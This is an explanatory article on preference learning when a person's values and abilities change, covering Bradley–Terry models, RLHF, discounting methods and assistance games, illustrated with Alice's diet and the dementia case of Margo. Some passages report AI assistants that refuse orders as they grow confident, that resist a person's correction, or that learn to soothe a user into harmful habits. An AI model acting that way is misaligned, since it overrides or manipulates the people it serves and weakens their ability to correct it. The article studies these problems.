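# Learning a Person's Preferences When Their Abilities and Values Change

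## How preference learning assumes a person who stays the same

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods for estimating what a person wants from their choices, ratings or demonstrations, so that a computer system can act on the estimate. Developers use these methods to train chatbots, recommender systems and robots, largely because nobody can write down everything they care about as a formula. The principal is the person an assistant acts for, whether the assistant is a human being or a program. Most preference-learning methods treat the principal's preferences as fixed, both while the system learns and afterwards while it acts. But people's values shift, their judgment matures or declines, and the assistant itself can cause these changes. Preference drift is change over time in the preferences a system is trying to learn. It raises the question of whether an assistant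 should serve the earlier preferences or the later ones. Philosophers and lawyers have argued over a version of that question about dementia since the 1980s.

### Alice and Margo

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a user named Alice who, for health reasons, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant has to choose between her original request and her current one. They add that an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits, and she could end up content with a diet that would once have horrified her.

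The neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease, while he was at medical school. She was 55, according to *Losing persons*, an article on dementia and pastoral care. Every day she made the same painting, and she skipped around in the mystery novel she was reading, apparently at random. As Carter (2022) recounts in *Advance Directives*, she also did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik nonetheless called her "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known". The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later asked readers to suppose that Margo had signed an advance directive, an instruction that a person gives while able to decide and that applies after they lose the ability. Margo's directive would refuse lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* retells a harsher version, in which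 the directive also allows others to kill her if she contracts another serious disease. In this scenario, she now needs treatment and is plainly enjoying her life.

In both cases an earlier wish conflicts with a later one. As far as the story goes, Alice still understands what she once asked for and why, while Margo probably does not. Dworkin and his critics disagree mainly about how much that loss of understanding matters.

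### From choices to scores

A system that learns preferences from choices needs some assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a hidden score, r, for how much the person would like it. The person tends to choose the option with the higher score, but not always, and the probability that they choose A over B is

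P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably a person's choices follow their preferences. Suppose that a salad scores 2 for Alice, a burger scores 1, and β is 1. The difference in scores times β is 1, so the probability that she picks the salad is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. If β is 3, the probability rises to about 95%. If β is 0, she picks at random, regardless of how much she prefers salad.

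*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also sets out a derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula. It assumes that a random disturbance raises or lowers each option's score at the moment of choice, and that the person takes the option with the highest resulting score. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the formula follows exactly. The model therefore treats mistakes as random noise that favours no particular option and does not accumulate or get worse over the years.

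Preference learning runs the calculation backwards, inferring scores from choices. If Alice picks the salad at 73 meals out of 100, then β times the difference in scores must be about 1. Her choices determine only that product, so a β of 1 with a difference of 1 fits them as well as a β of one half with a difference of 2. Kaufmann and colleagues note that recovering β requires a calibration case in which the scores are already known, and that the common form of the model sets β to 1. This matters when a person changes. If Alice goes from picking the salad 95% of the time to 73%, she may care a third as much about the difference as she did, or she may care just as much and choose a third as reliably. Her choices fit both explanations equally well.

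### Three ways of using the scores

Reward modelling applies this idea to large numbers of comparisons. A reward model is a function fitted to a person's choices that scores how much they would like an outcome. For a chatbot, each item of data consists of a prompt, the answer a person preferred and the answer they rejected. Engineers usually modify a language model to output a single number, then train it to score preferred answers above rejected ones. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. This is about 0.31 if the probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt does not change the penalty, so only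 the differences between scores are meaningful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers use to tune chatbots, the system then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that the labels are judgments people make under particular instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure. The standard item of data, as the same text defines it, does not record these conditions or the date of the judgment.

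Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour instead of from stated comparisons. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and infers that they want coffee. The inference depends on how skilled the algorithm assumes the person is. Early algorithms assume that the person acts optimally, while later ones assume near-optimal behaviour with noise, so that the person takes better actions more often, much as in the Bradley–Terry model. Many reward functions usually still fit the same behaviour, so the algorithm needs a further rule to pick one for the whole record, whether the record covers a morning or several years.

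An assistance game models a person and an assistant who share a goal that only the person knows, so the assistant has reason to watch, ask and learn while it helps. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced, the quantities that encode the goal are explicitly "static", so the person's goal stays the same while the world changes from one step to the next.

### Where the person stops moving

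Classical preference learning uses a single reward function for everyone who supplied labels. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead assumes many types of people, each with an intrinsic reward function, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate reward model for every user. Both designs can represent differences between Alice and her neighbour, but not changes in Alice's own preferences from one year to the next, because each user's model is fitted to all of that user's comparisons at once.

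*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling comparisons from many evaluators yields a single score that depends on the sampling and the fitting procedure, not a neutral "human preference". Pooling one person's comparisons across dates has the same defect. Suppose Alice picks salad over a burger at 90 of 100 meals in January and at 10 of 100 in June. With β set to 1, salad's fitted score is 2.2 points above the burger's in January and 2.2 points below it in June. The 200 meals together contain 100 salads and 100 burgers, so the best-fitting difference is zero, which implies that Alice is indifferent even though she had a clear preference in both months. If January had supplied 300 meals at the same rate, salads would make up 70% of the pooled data and score 0.85 points higher than burgers. An assistant acting on that score in June would keep choosing salad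 only because more of the data came from January.

Using a single β similarly assumes that a person's ability stays the same. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, observe that developers typically keep β constant across annotators and comparisons, although people judge worse in some circumstances, for instance when pressed for time. They instead vary β by using a language model to estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a known bias. The more likely this is, the less the choice counts. When they trained models on data in which the biased answer won three times as often as the sound one, the adjusted models picked the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the ordinary way. However, the method adjusts β separately for each comparison and does not track changes in a person's judgment over months.

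*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found in tests on simulated people that overestimating β, and so their reliability, harmed the inference more than underestimating it. Under the formula, when two options differ by one point, a person with a β of 1 picks the worse one 27% of the time, and a person with a β of 5 does so less than 1% of the time. A system that assumes a β of 5 will therefore take a single slip as strong evidence that the person prefers what they picked. If engineers set β while the principal's judgment was at its best and that judgment later declines, the system's β will be too high.

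The assumption of a fixed person is probably harmless for some jobs, such as when annotators judge which answer is clearer and finish labelling within a few weeks. Developers can also collect fresh comparisons and train again, which Kaufmann and colleagues list as an advantage of human feedback. But each round of retraining still assumes a fixed person, and someone must decide what to do with the old data. Some research drops the assumption. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies reward functions that vary over time, and makes the problem tractable by favouring explanations in which the reward switches only a few times. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses an algorithm that can follow a reward that jumps, because its corrections stay the same size instead of shrinking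 as data accumulate, although the learner it observes is another algorithm rather than a person.

### What can change in a person

Carroll and colleagues use the term cognitive state, written θ, for everything in a person that determines how they evaluate outcomes at a given moment, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The term's breadth is convenient, but it helps an assistant deciding what to do about Alice's burger to separate four possibilities.

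Her values may have changed so that she now cares more about pleasure and less about a long life. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that such changes are ordinary and partly follow the stages of life. Adolescents respond strongly to rewards and to the approval of their peers, while older people give more weight to emotional stability and close relationships.

Alice's beliefs may have changed while her values stayed the same. Perhaps a doctor has told her that her blood tests are normal, or she wrongly thinks that this burger is healthy. In either case, her scores for the two meals change, though she wants the same things from life as before. Kanwal and Tran's model separates a person's beliefs about the world from their preferences for a similar reason. A reward model that scores meals directly, rather than what Alice hopes to get from them, mixes her beliefs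 with her preferences.

A passing mood could also explain Alice's request for fast food. Hunger and arousal reliably change how impatient people are and how they weigh risks. People who plan to wait for the better of two distant rewards also often take the smaller one as it comes within reach, even though they have learned nothing new. Alice may have foreseen such a reversal and given her first instruction to guard against it.

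Finally, her ability to choose well may have changed. She may no longer remember the reasons for her diet long enough to weigh them against the burger. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this only as a lower β, meaning more random choices, but Horter and colleagues point out that human error is often systematic. Someone who forgets every warning about her health will err towards the burger each time.

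People's abilities can also improve if they are still learning a task while a system learns from them. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) studies this case and finds evidence that treating their behaviour as fixed harms inference. It also reports the surprising result that learners can be more informative than experts in several settings, because changes in their behaviour help distinguish between reward functions that would explain fixed behaviour equally well.

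### Capacity for a particular decision

Medicine and law use a narrower term for the ability to choose, decision-making capacity, which means the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it must be made. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* provides that a person lacks capacity "in relation to a matter" if, "at the material time", an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. A person's age or appearance is not enough to establish a lack of capacity. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) explain that the loss may be partial or temporary, that capacity may fluctuate, and that someone may lack it for one matter and have it for another.

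Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, describes a patient who can no longer run complicated business affairs but can still understand what matters in choosing between staying at home and entering an institution. He also mentions patients whose wishes change radically from one lucid period to the next. His own theory of autonomy relies on a general capacity to direct one's life by a coherent set of values, but he accepts that competence varies from task to task. A patient with an infection may be too confused to consent to an operation on Monday but able to decide about it by Thursday.

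Capacity grows as well as declines. A six-year-old who cannot weigh the risks of an operation may be able to at sixteen, and may manage smaller decisions long before that. The Act's wording fits children less well than people who are ill, because a healthy six-year-old has no impairment of the mind or brain.

β is an unreliable measure of capacity. Many smokers have full capacity to decide about smoking and would rather not smoke, so their choices match their considered preferences poorly. Margo painted the same picture every day. A system that learned from her choice of pastime would assign her a high β because she was so predictable, but that number would not show whether she could understand a decision to refuse treatment.

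## Reward models that follow drifting preferences

Developers can keep a reward model current with a person's preferences by refitting it as new choices come in and giving older ones less weight. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much preferences change. Two recent studies measured that change by asking the same people the same questions several times.

### Asking the same question again

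Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as their years on the waiting list, the years of life a transplant would add and any past violent crimes. They judged 60 pairs in each session and could attend up to five sessions, about two days apart. Six pairs came up twice in every session, in a shuffled layout that made them hard to recognise. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

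On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so least when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. Keswani and colleagues call this response instability. It does not by itself show that anyone's values changed, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same inconsistency for a person whose values never change. Someone with a β of 1 who scores one patient 2.2 points above the other will still pick the lower-scoring patient 10% of the time, and gaps from about 1.4 to 2.8 points produce the whole range from 20% down to 6%. The model also predicts more reversals when the scores are closer.

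The study's measure of model instability is better evidence of change. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session. They checked how often the models from two sessions agreed about 10,000 random pairs, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). If a person were noisy but unchanging, models from sessions a week apart should agree as well as those from two days apart. Some participants therefore seem to have changed how they decided within about a week.

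Both kinds of instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 participants who were less stable than the median on both measures with the 147 who were more stable on both. For neural networks trained on one person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. For a version of the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, it was 5 points higher, though this model predicted every group worse than the individual networks did. In three of the four comparisons, errors for the unstable group also became more frequent as more questions passed since training. Drift would cause that increase, while noise alone would explain only the higher error rate.

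### Life events and outdated preferences

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those for spicy food or competitive settings, on a seven-point scale. They also named something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated those six again.

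The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events they analysed, 17.5% met that standard. The share rises to 46% if the threshold is two points and falls to 7% if it is four. The analysis leaves out events that participants cancelled or postponed, which could have shown how much ratings change when the event doesn't happen. The participants are also hardly typical of the public, since 87% of them worked in data annotation or AI training.

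Li and colleagues used these results to build a test for AI assistants. Their program samples how a simulated user's preferences change over six months, and language models then write conversations that reflect those changes. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but never states the new preference. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model being tested has to pick the reply that suits her current preference from five options. One of the five is written in the style she used to prefer.

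The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The scores were low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history. Preference change itself had a smaller effect, with models averaging 25.1% on preferences that had changed and 27.9% on those that had not. Their wrong answers matched the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from finding any preference at all in a history of about 4,300 messages.

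In a smaller experiment, the researchers isolated the failure to update by giving two newer models only the relevant conversations for each of 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised the scores by 22 and 11 percentage points. People can usually infer the new preference without that sentence. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority chose the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions.

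An assistant that revised its beliefs about a user after every large event would still often be wrong, because more than four in five events in the human study produced no change of the size Li and colleagues were looking for. Asking the user would usually work better.

### Giving old choices less weight

The main technical fix for drifting preferences is to give old data less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) does this for direct preference optimization, a way of training a chatbot on people's comparisons of answers without building a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization, an answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the chatbot being trained to its probability under the original model. Training adjusts the chatbot to make these scores fit people's choices under the Bradley–Terry formula.

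Son and colleagues' version is called non-stationary direct preference optimization. It starts by letting each score in the Bradley–Terry formula depend on the date, t, so that r(A) becomes r(A, t). Estimating a separate set of scores for every past date would take far more data than anyone has. The method estimates only the scores at the present time, T, and treats older choices as weaker evidence about them. Each recorded choice contributes a penalty:

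γ^(T − t − 1) × (−log P(the recorded choice, using the scores at time T))

The discount, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. A choice from the latest period has a weight of 1, and the weight is multiplied by γ for each period further back. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary direct preference optimization.

The mathematics allows any pattern of change, gradual or sudden, as long as the numbers that encode the person's preferences move a total distance of no more than B, the "variation budget". The best discount for the guarantee is then γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where d is how many numbers encode the preferences and T is the number of periods of data. Nobody knows B in advance for a real person, but in one of Son and colleagues' simulations, with 8 such numbers and 100 periods, the preferences move a distance of about 3.1, which gives a discount of about 0.94.

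The guarantee limits how far the trained system can fall short of the best possible one for the person's present preferences. With the amount of drift held fixed, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. When preferences don't change, standard methods achieve n^(−1/2), so halving the shortfall takes only four times as much data. The proof covers a simplified class of models and requires some data from every period.

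Son and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model, on data with artificial drift. In one dataset, survey opinions moved over 100 periods from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method predicted the final opinions more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. In other datasets, the source of the labels switched partway through from one automatic scoring model to another. Discounting did better by as much as 20 points when the switch came late and affected most of the comparisons. Without drift, the two methods did equally well.

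These experiments show that the method can track labels that change over time. However, the early and late labels came from different countries or different scoring models, so no individual changed their mind. The researchers also designed the experiments to count the last labels as correct. For one dataset, they set the discount using the date of the switch, which a developer would rarely know.

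### What happens to Alice's instruction

With a discount of 0.95, a choice 14 periods old counts 0.95^14, or about 0.49. One that is 100 periods old counts about 0.006.

Alice's 100 January meals (90 salads) and 100 June meals (10 salads) made her look indifferent when they were pooled with equal weight. If a period is a week and the two batches of meals are 22 weeks apart, each January meal has a weight of 0.32, and the burger's fitted score is 0.87 points above the salad's, well short of her true June difference of 2.2. If a period is a day, the January meals have almost no weight and the fitted difference is 2.2. The result depends on the engineer's choice of period as much as on γ.

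Suppose Alice's instruction to refuse her unhealthy food also dates from January. If the system records it as one more choice of salad over burger, and a period is a day, the instruction loses half its weight in two weeks. After 100 days, one new choice of a burger weighs as much as about 169 such instructions. Her meal choices keep their influence because she makes new ones every day. But people rarely repeat an instruction they mean to last, and a wish about medical treatment may hold for years without anyone asking about it again. Because the weight depends only on the date, a choice made after an hour's reflection counts as much as a snack ordered the same afternoon.

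Discounting also discards information when nothing has changed. If Alice makes one choice per period, her entire history provides about as much statistical information as 39 equally weighted choices, because (1 + 0.95)/(1 − 0.95) = 39, no matter how many years she uses the assistant. A larger γ would keep more of the history but respond more slowly to a real change.

### Forgetting only what has changed

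Most changes affect only some of a person's preferences. Alice may go back to burgers and still dislike fish as much as ever, but discounting weakens both learned preferences at the same rate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) is designed to forget only outdated preferences. The system picks one of several answers, receives the user's rating, and tracks its certainty about each aspect of the user's taste. In standard methods of this kind, certainty can only grow. When a prediction is surprisingly bad, PEARL lowers its certainty about the aspects involved and leaves the rest unchanged.

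The system keeps a running average of its errors for each user, weighting the old average at 30% and the latest error at 70%. An error counts as surprising if it exceeds this average. Suppose the average is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system predicts a rating of 0.8 for a long answer but the user gives it 0.2. The error of 0.6 exceeds the average, so the system becomes less certain about long answers. The average also rises to 0.45, which makes the system try less familiar options. As its predictions improve, the average falls and the system goes back to picking the options it predicts the user will rate highest.

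Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this method on ratings that 1,500 people gave to answers from 21 language models, with simulated changes in preference. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discount all old data or drop it after a fixed time. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always picking the predicted favourite. But a careless rating can trigger the mechanism as easily as a change of taste can, and the mechanism activated in about 40% of interactions.

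Another approach is to wait for stronger evidence of a change. Change-point detection looks for when the process behind a series of observations shifts. A classic method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence for a shift. Suppose Alice used to pick salad over a burger nine times in ten, and the system is watching for a switch to one in ten. Each burger adds log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to the total, and each salad subtracts the same amount, though the total never falls below zero. If the alarm is set at 6, three burgers in a row set it off. If her habits had not changed, the chance of her picking burgers at any given three meals in a row would be one in a thousand.

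*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies groups of learning programs, not people, separates detecting a change from deciding how to respond to it. This suits assistants well because an alarm could lead the assistant to ask Alice whether she still wants her January instruction enforced, whereas a discount would just let the instruction fade. Her answer would matter because a bad week at work could also lead her to eat three burgers in a row.

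Sometimes a person's scoring standards change while their preferences stay the same. A seven in the morning may mean what a five means by the evening. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a method for learning from a person who scores an agent's behaviour in real time, compares scores only if they fall within the same five seconds and ignores differences below 5% of the scale. This removes the effect of slow shifts in how strictly someone scores, but it also means the method never directly compares an early score with a late one.

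### Keeping outdated preferences on record

Many assistants store what they learn about a user as written notes instead of scores. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) argues that designers of these memories have focused on storing and finding notes and neglected updating them. Tests have begun to cover updating. *EvoArena* (2026), for example, includes simulated users whose preferences change up to five times, and checks whether an assistant can tell current preferences from outdated ones.

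Overwriting a note is the simplest way to update it, but this erases the record of what the user thought before. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write each note with four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it covers, and its status. The status can be active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. A retracted preference may still be true of the person, since someone who enjoys spicy food might be tired of hearing about it.

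On two benchmarks, one for answering questions and one for tasks such as ordering deliveries, this design did better than the other memory systems Lu and colleagues tested. On the second benchmark, it also did better than giving the assistant the user's full history. The design builds its notes afresh from the original conversations for each request, which may matter. When Li and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon take notes on the relevant conversations and answer from those notes alone, the models' scores fell to 21.5% and 42%, even though they were instructed to record any preference that had changed.

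For Alice, the advantage over discounting is that a note can preserve her January instruction and the health reasons she gave in readable form. But the model that writes the note still has to choose the instruction's status. If it marks the instruction as superseded when she asks for a burger, her request overrides the instruction just as it would under discounting, although a person reviewing the notes could at least see what happened.

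An assistant that remembers more about a person may also apply their preferences where they are irrelevant. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant that recommends fast tracks to someone who wants help falling asleep, because it has stored their liking for strong rhythms. In their tests, people ignored an irrelevant preference 86% of the time, while GPT-5, now an older model, did so 12% of the time.

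### Fatigue or a change of view

Suppose two versions of Alice each chose salad nine times in ten until June and have chosen burgers nine times in ten since. One has decided she would rather enjoy her food than live a few years longer. The other has a new baby, sleeps four hours a night and takes whatever is quickest. Their records are identical, so any method that uses only choices and dates must give both women the same scores, whatever discount it uses. A third Alice, who can no longer keep her reasons in mind long enough to weigh them, could leave the same record.

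Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, model this problem by letting the scores in the Bradley–Terry model depend on the rater's hidden state, such as their mood or attention. If states vary independently around a normal level, their effects mostly average out like ordinary noise, but the effects of a lasting shift do not. Suppose Alice picks salad at 90% of dinners when rested and 30% when exhausted, and she is exhausted half the time. Overall she picks it at 60% of dinners, which gives a score difference of 0.41 instead of the 2.2 she shows when rested, and collecting more dinners will not correct the error. If the exhaustion is recent, discounting older choices makes the error larger because it gives the rested dinners less weight. The paper proposes a way to look for such effects in chatbot training data but does not measure them. It notes that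 the datasets often include timestamps but seldom record workload or breaks.

The same ambiguity arose with real people in the kidney study. Participants who answered repeated questions consistently tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have been tired and taking shortcuts, in which case a system should learn from the earlier sessions. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are a better guide. Discounting favours the later answers in both cases. The researchers conclude that reweighting suits genuine changes and noise-resistant methods suit random ones, but that it is often impossible to tell from choices alone which kind a person has undergone.

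Repeating questions can help separate momentary slips from lasting changes. If Alice picks salad with a probability of 90%, two answers on the same evening will differ 18% of the time. If that probability has fallen to 10% by June, her January and June answers will differ 82% of the time, far more often than noise alone would explain. But a lasting change in her answers doesn't have to mean her values changed, since three months of broken sleep could also cause it. Response times may help a little. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* shows that they can make it possible to recover reward parameters that yes-or-no choices leave undetermined, though a slow answer could still come from either tiredness or careful thought. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons.

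Even a perfect explanation of why Alice changed would not settle whether the assistant should follow her earlier or later wishes. Discounting older choices assumes that it should follow her latest preferences, including any that its own suggestions helped to shape. Son and colleagues state that they treat present preferences as the most important. They also mention that the same method could target another date by discounting choices according to their distance from it in either direction. An engineer could therefore centre the weights on January, when Alice gave her instruction, or on June, when she asked for the burger, but could not tell from her record of meals which was right.

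## Assistance games with a person who changes

The methods described so far fit scores to an existing record of choices. In an assistance game, the person and the assistant act side by side, so the person can teach and the assistant can ask. Alice could tell the assistant when she changes her mind, but the original version of the game assumes that what she wants never changes, so an assistant built on it can mistake her new wishes for errors.

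### A goal drawn once

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game for two players, a human and a robot. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after any pair of actions. A reward function scores what happens, and the scores depend on a hidden parameter, θ. Here θ encodes only what the human wants, while Carroll and colleagues use the same letter for a broader cognitive state. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

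The game starts with a random draw of the first world state and θ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. The state then changes and they play again with the same θ. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected total reward.

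Because the human and the robot share the reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns. In one example, a human makes two items and a robot then makes a larger batch of 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a human working alone would make two paperclips, because they are worth slightly more. But the robot might infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If the human instead makes one of each and the robot infers that the human values the two almost equally, it makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51.

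The robot's belief is the probability it assigns to each possible θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on this belief and the current state. This makes the game much easier to solve, but it also means the robot no longer needs the date of an observation once it has updated its belief.

Until recently, researchers had solved only small games of this kind, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up to a Minecraft building game with more than 10^400 possible goals. Here θ is a house blueprint that only the human player can see. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the player's next actions, and the assistant uses these predictions to search ahead for useful moves. Participants rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert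 human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation. The AssistanceZero assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. But the blueprint stayed the same throughout each game, so the experiments don't show what would happen if a player decided halfway through that they wanted taller walls.

### How certainty shuts out later evidence

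Suppose an assistant assumes that Alice prefers either salad or burgers and that she picks her preferred meal nine times in ten. Each salad multiplies the odds that she prefers salad by nine, and each burger divides them by nine. Starting from even odds, her 90 salads and 10 burgers in January bring the odds to 9^80 to 1, or roughly 10^76 to 1. In June she eats 90 burgers and 10 salads. If the salads are spread evenly through the month, the assistant's best guess remains salad until the end of those 100 meals, when the odds return to even.

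If the assistant had been completely certain in January, no number of burgers would change its belief. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier probability of each possibility by how well that possibility predicts the new evidence, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero. The assistant would treat every burger as one of her occasional slips.

Allowing for change greatly affects what the assistant infers. If it assumes a 1% chance before each meal that Alice's preference has switched, then after a long run of salads followed by three burgers, it puts the probability that she prefers salad at about 10%. Carroll and colleagues define a general model in which θ can change at every step, partly in response to what the assistant does. They point out that tracking θ doesn't determine which θ to use when judging the outcome.

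Learning a fixed θ also makes an assistant less obedient over time. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that the best possible robot follows every order only if the human never makes a mistake. Otherwise, its obedience falls as it learns θ, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human. This is an improvement as long as θ stays the same, because the orders it refuses are mistakes. But if Alice's preferences have changed, the robot will refuse orders that correctly express what she now wants.

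A person can be unable to correct a robot that is only moderately confident in a wrong guess about what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and have one more each to place. The low design needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall design needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot puts a probability of 70% on the tall design, but the person wants the low one and places a block at the side. The robot assumes that people build as if they were alone, so it expects this move every time from someone who wants the low design and half the time from someone who wants the tall one. It therefore raises the probability of the low design from 30% to 46%, which is still below half, and finishes the tall design. Placing the block on top would have confirmed the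 robot's mistake. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the tall design, a person who wants the low one has no move that corrects it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that the person chose the move to communicate. Someone who wanted the tall design would have put the block on top to remove any doubt, so a block at the side must mean the low design. This works from any starting belief short of certainty. However, the person must anticipate how the robot will interpret each move, which is a lot to expect of someone who is exhausted or losing their memory.

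The original game also assumes that the human knows θ, but people are often still finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who learns by trying options while a robot sees their requests but not how much they enjoy the results. Suppose Alice has an unlucky first experience with a new café and goes back to her usual one. A robot that always picks her most frequent request could keep her there forever, even if the new café is better on average. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen when a robot treats a learner as someone who already knows their preferences. They also find that people who learn badly on their own can be easy to help if their requests reveal how much they enjoyed the last option.

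### Preferences that differ each round

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study an online version of the game, in which θ can differ from one round to the next. Before play begins, "nature", which stands for whatever determines the person's preferences, fixes the entire sequence of θs for all T rounds. Each round then proceeds as follows:

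1. The human sees the current θ and acts.
2. The assistant sees the human's action, but not θ, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on their actions and the current θ.

The researchers measure success by assistance regret, which compares the players' total reward with what they could have earned by following the best fixed pair of rules, chosen with hindsight. The human's rule gives an action for each preference, and the assistant's rule gives a response to each action. These rules stay the same even though the preferences change, much as Alice might always say "something quick" when she wants a burger. In symbols,

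regret = α × (reward from the best fixed rules) − (reward earned)

The guarantees use an approximation factor, α, of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best rules would have earned an average of 0.9 per round, the players' target is an average of about 0.57.

The target is lower than the best possible score because finding the best rules is computationally hard. If the human has only ten possible signals, the assistant can give at most ten different responses, and it must choose the ten that together suit the most preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can keep regret low against a larger share of the best score unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

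The general method keeps regret over T rounds to at most about T^(3/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. Over 10,000 rounds, this is 1,000, or 0.1 per round, and the average keeps shrinking with more rounds. The human's algorithm computes what a planner controlling both players would do and rarely changes its rules, while the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when they do change. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a new rule for the assistant, the rate improves to about T^(1/2), which is 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. No method can improve on that dependence on T, apart from logarithms.

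An assistant could therefore cope with frequent changes in Alice's preferences without having to detect them, as long as she knows what she wants in each round and follows her part of the algorithm. But each round's reward depends only on her preference in that round, so her January instruction would count in June only if she still agreed with it.

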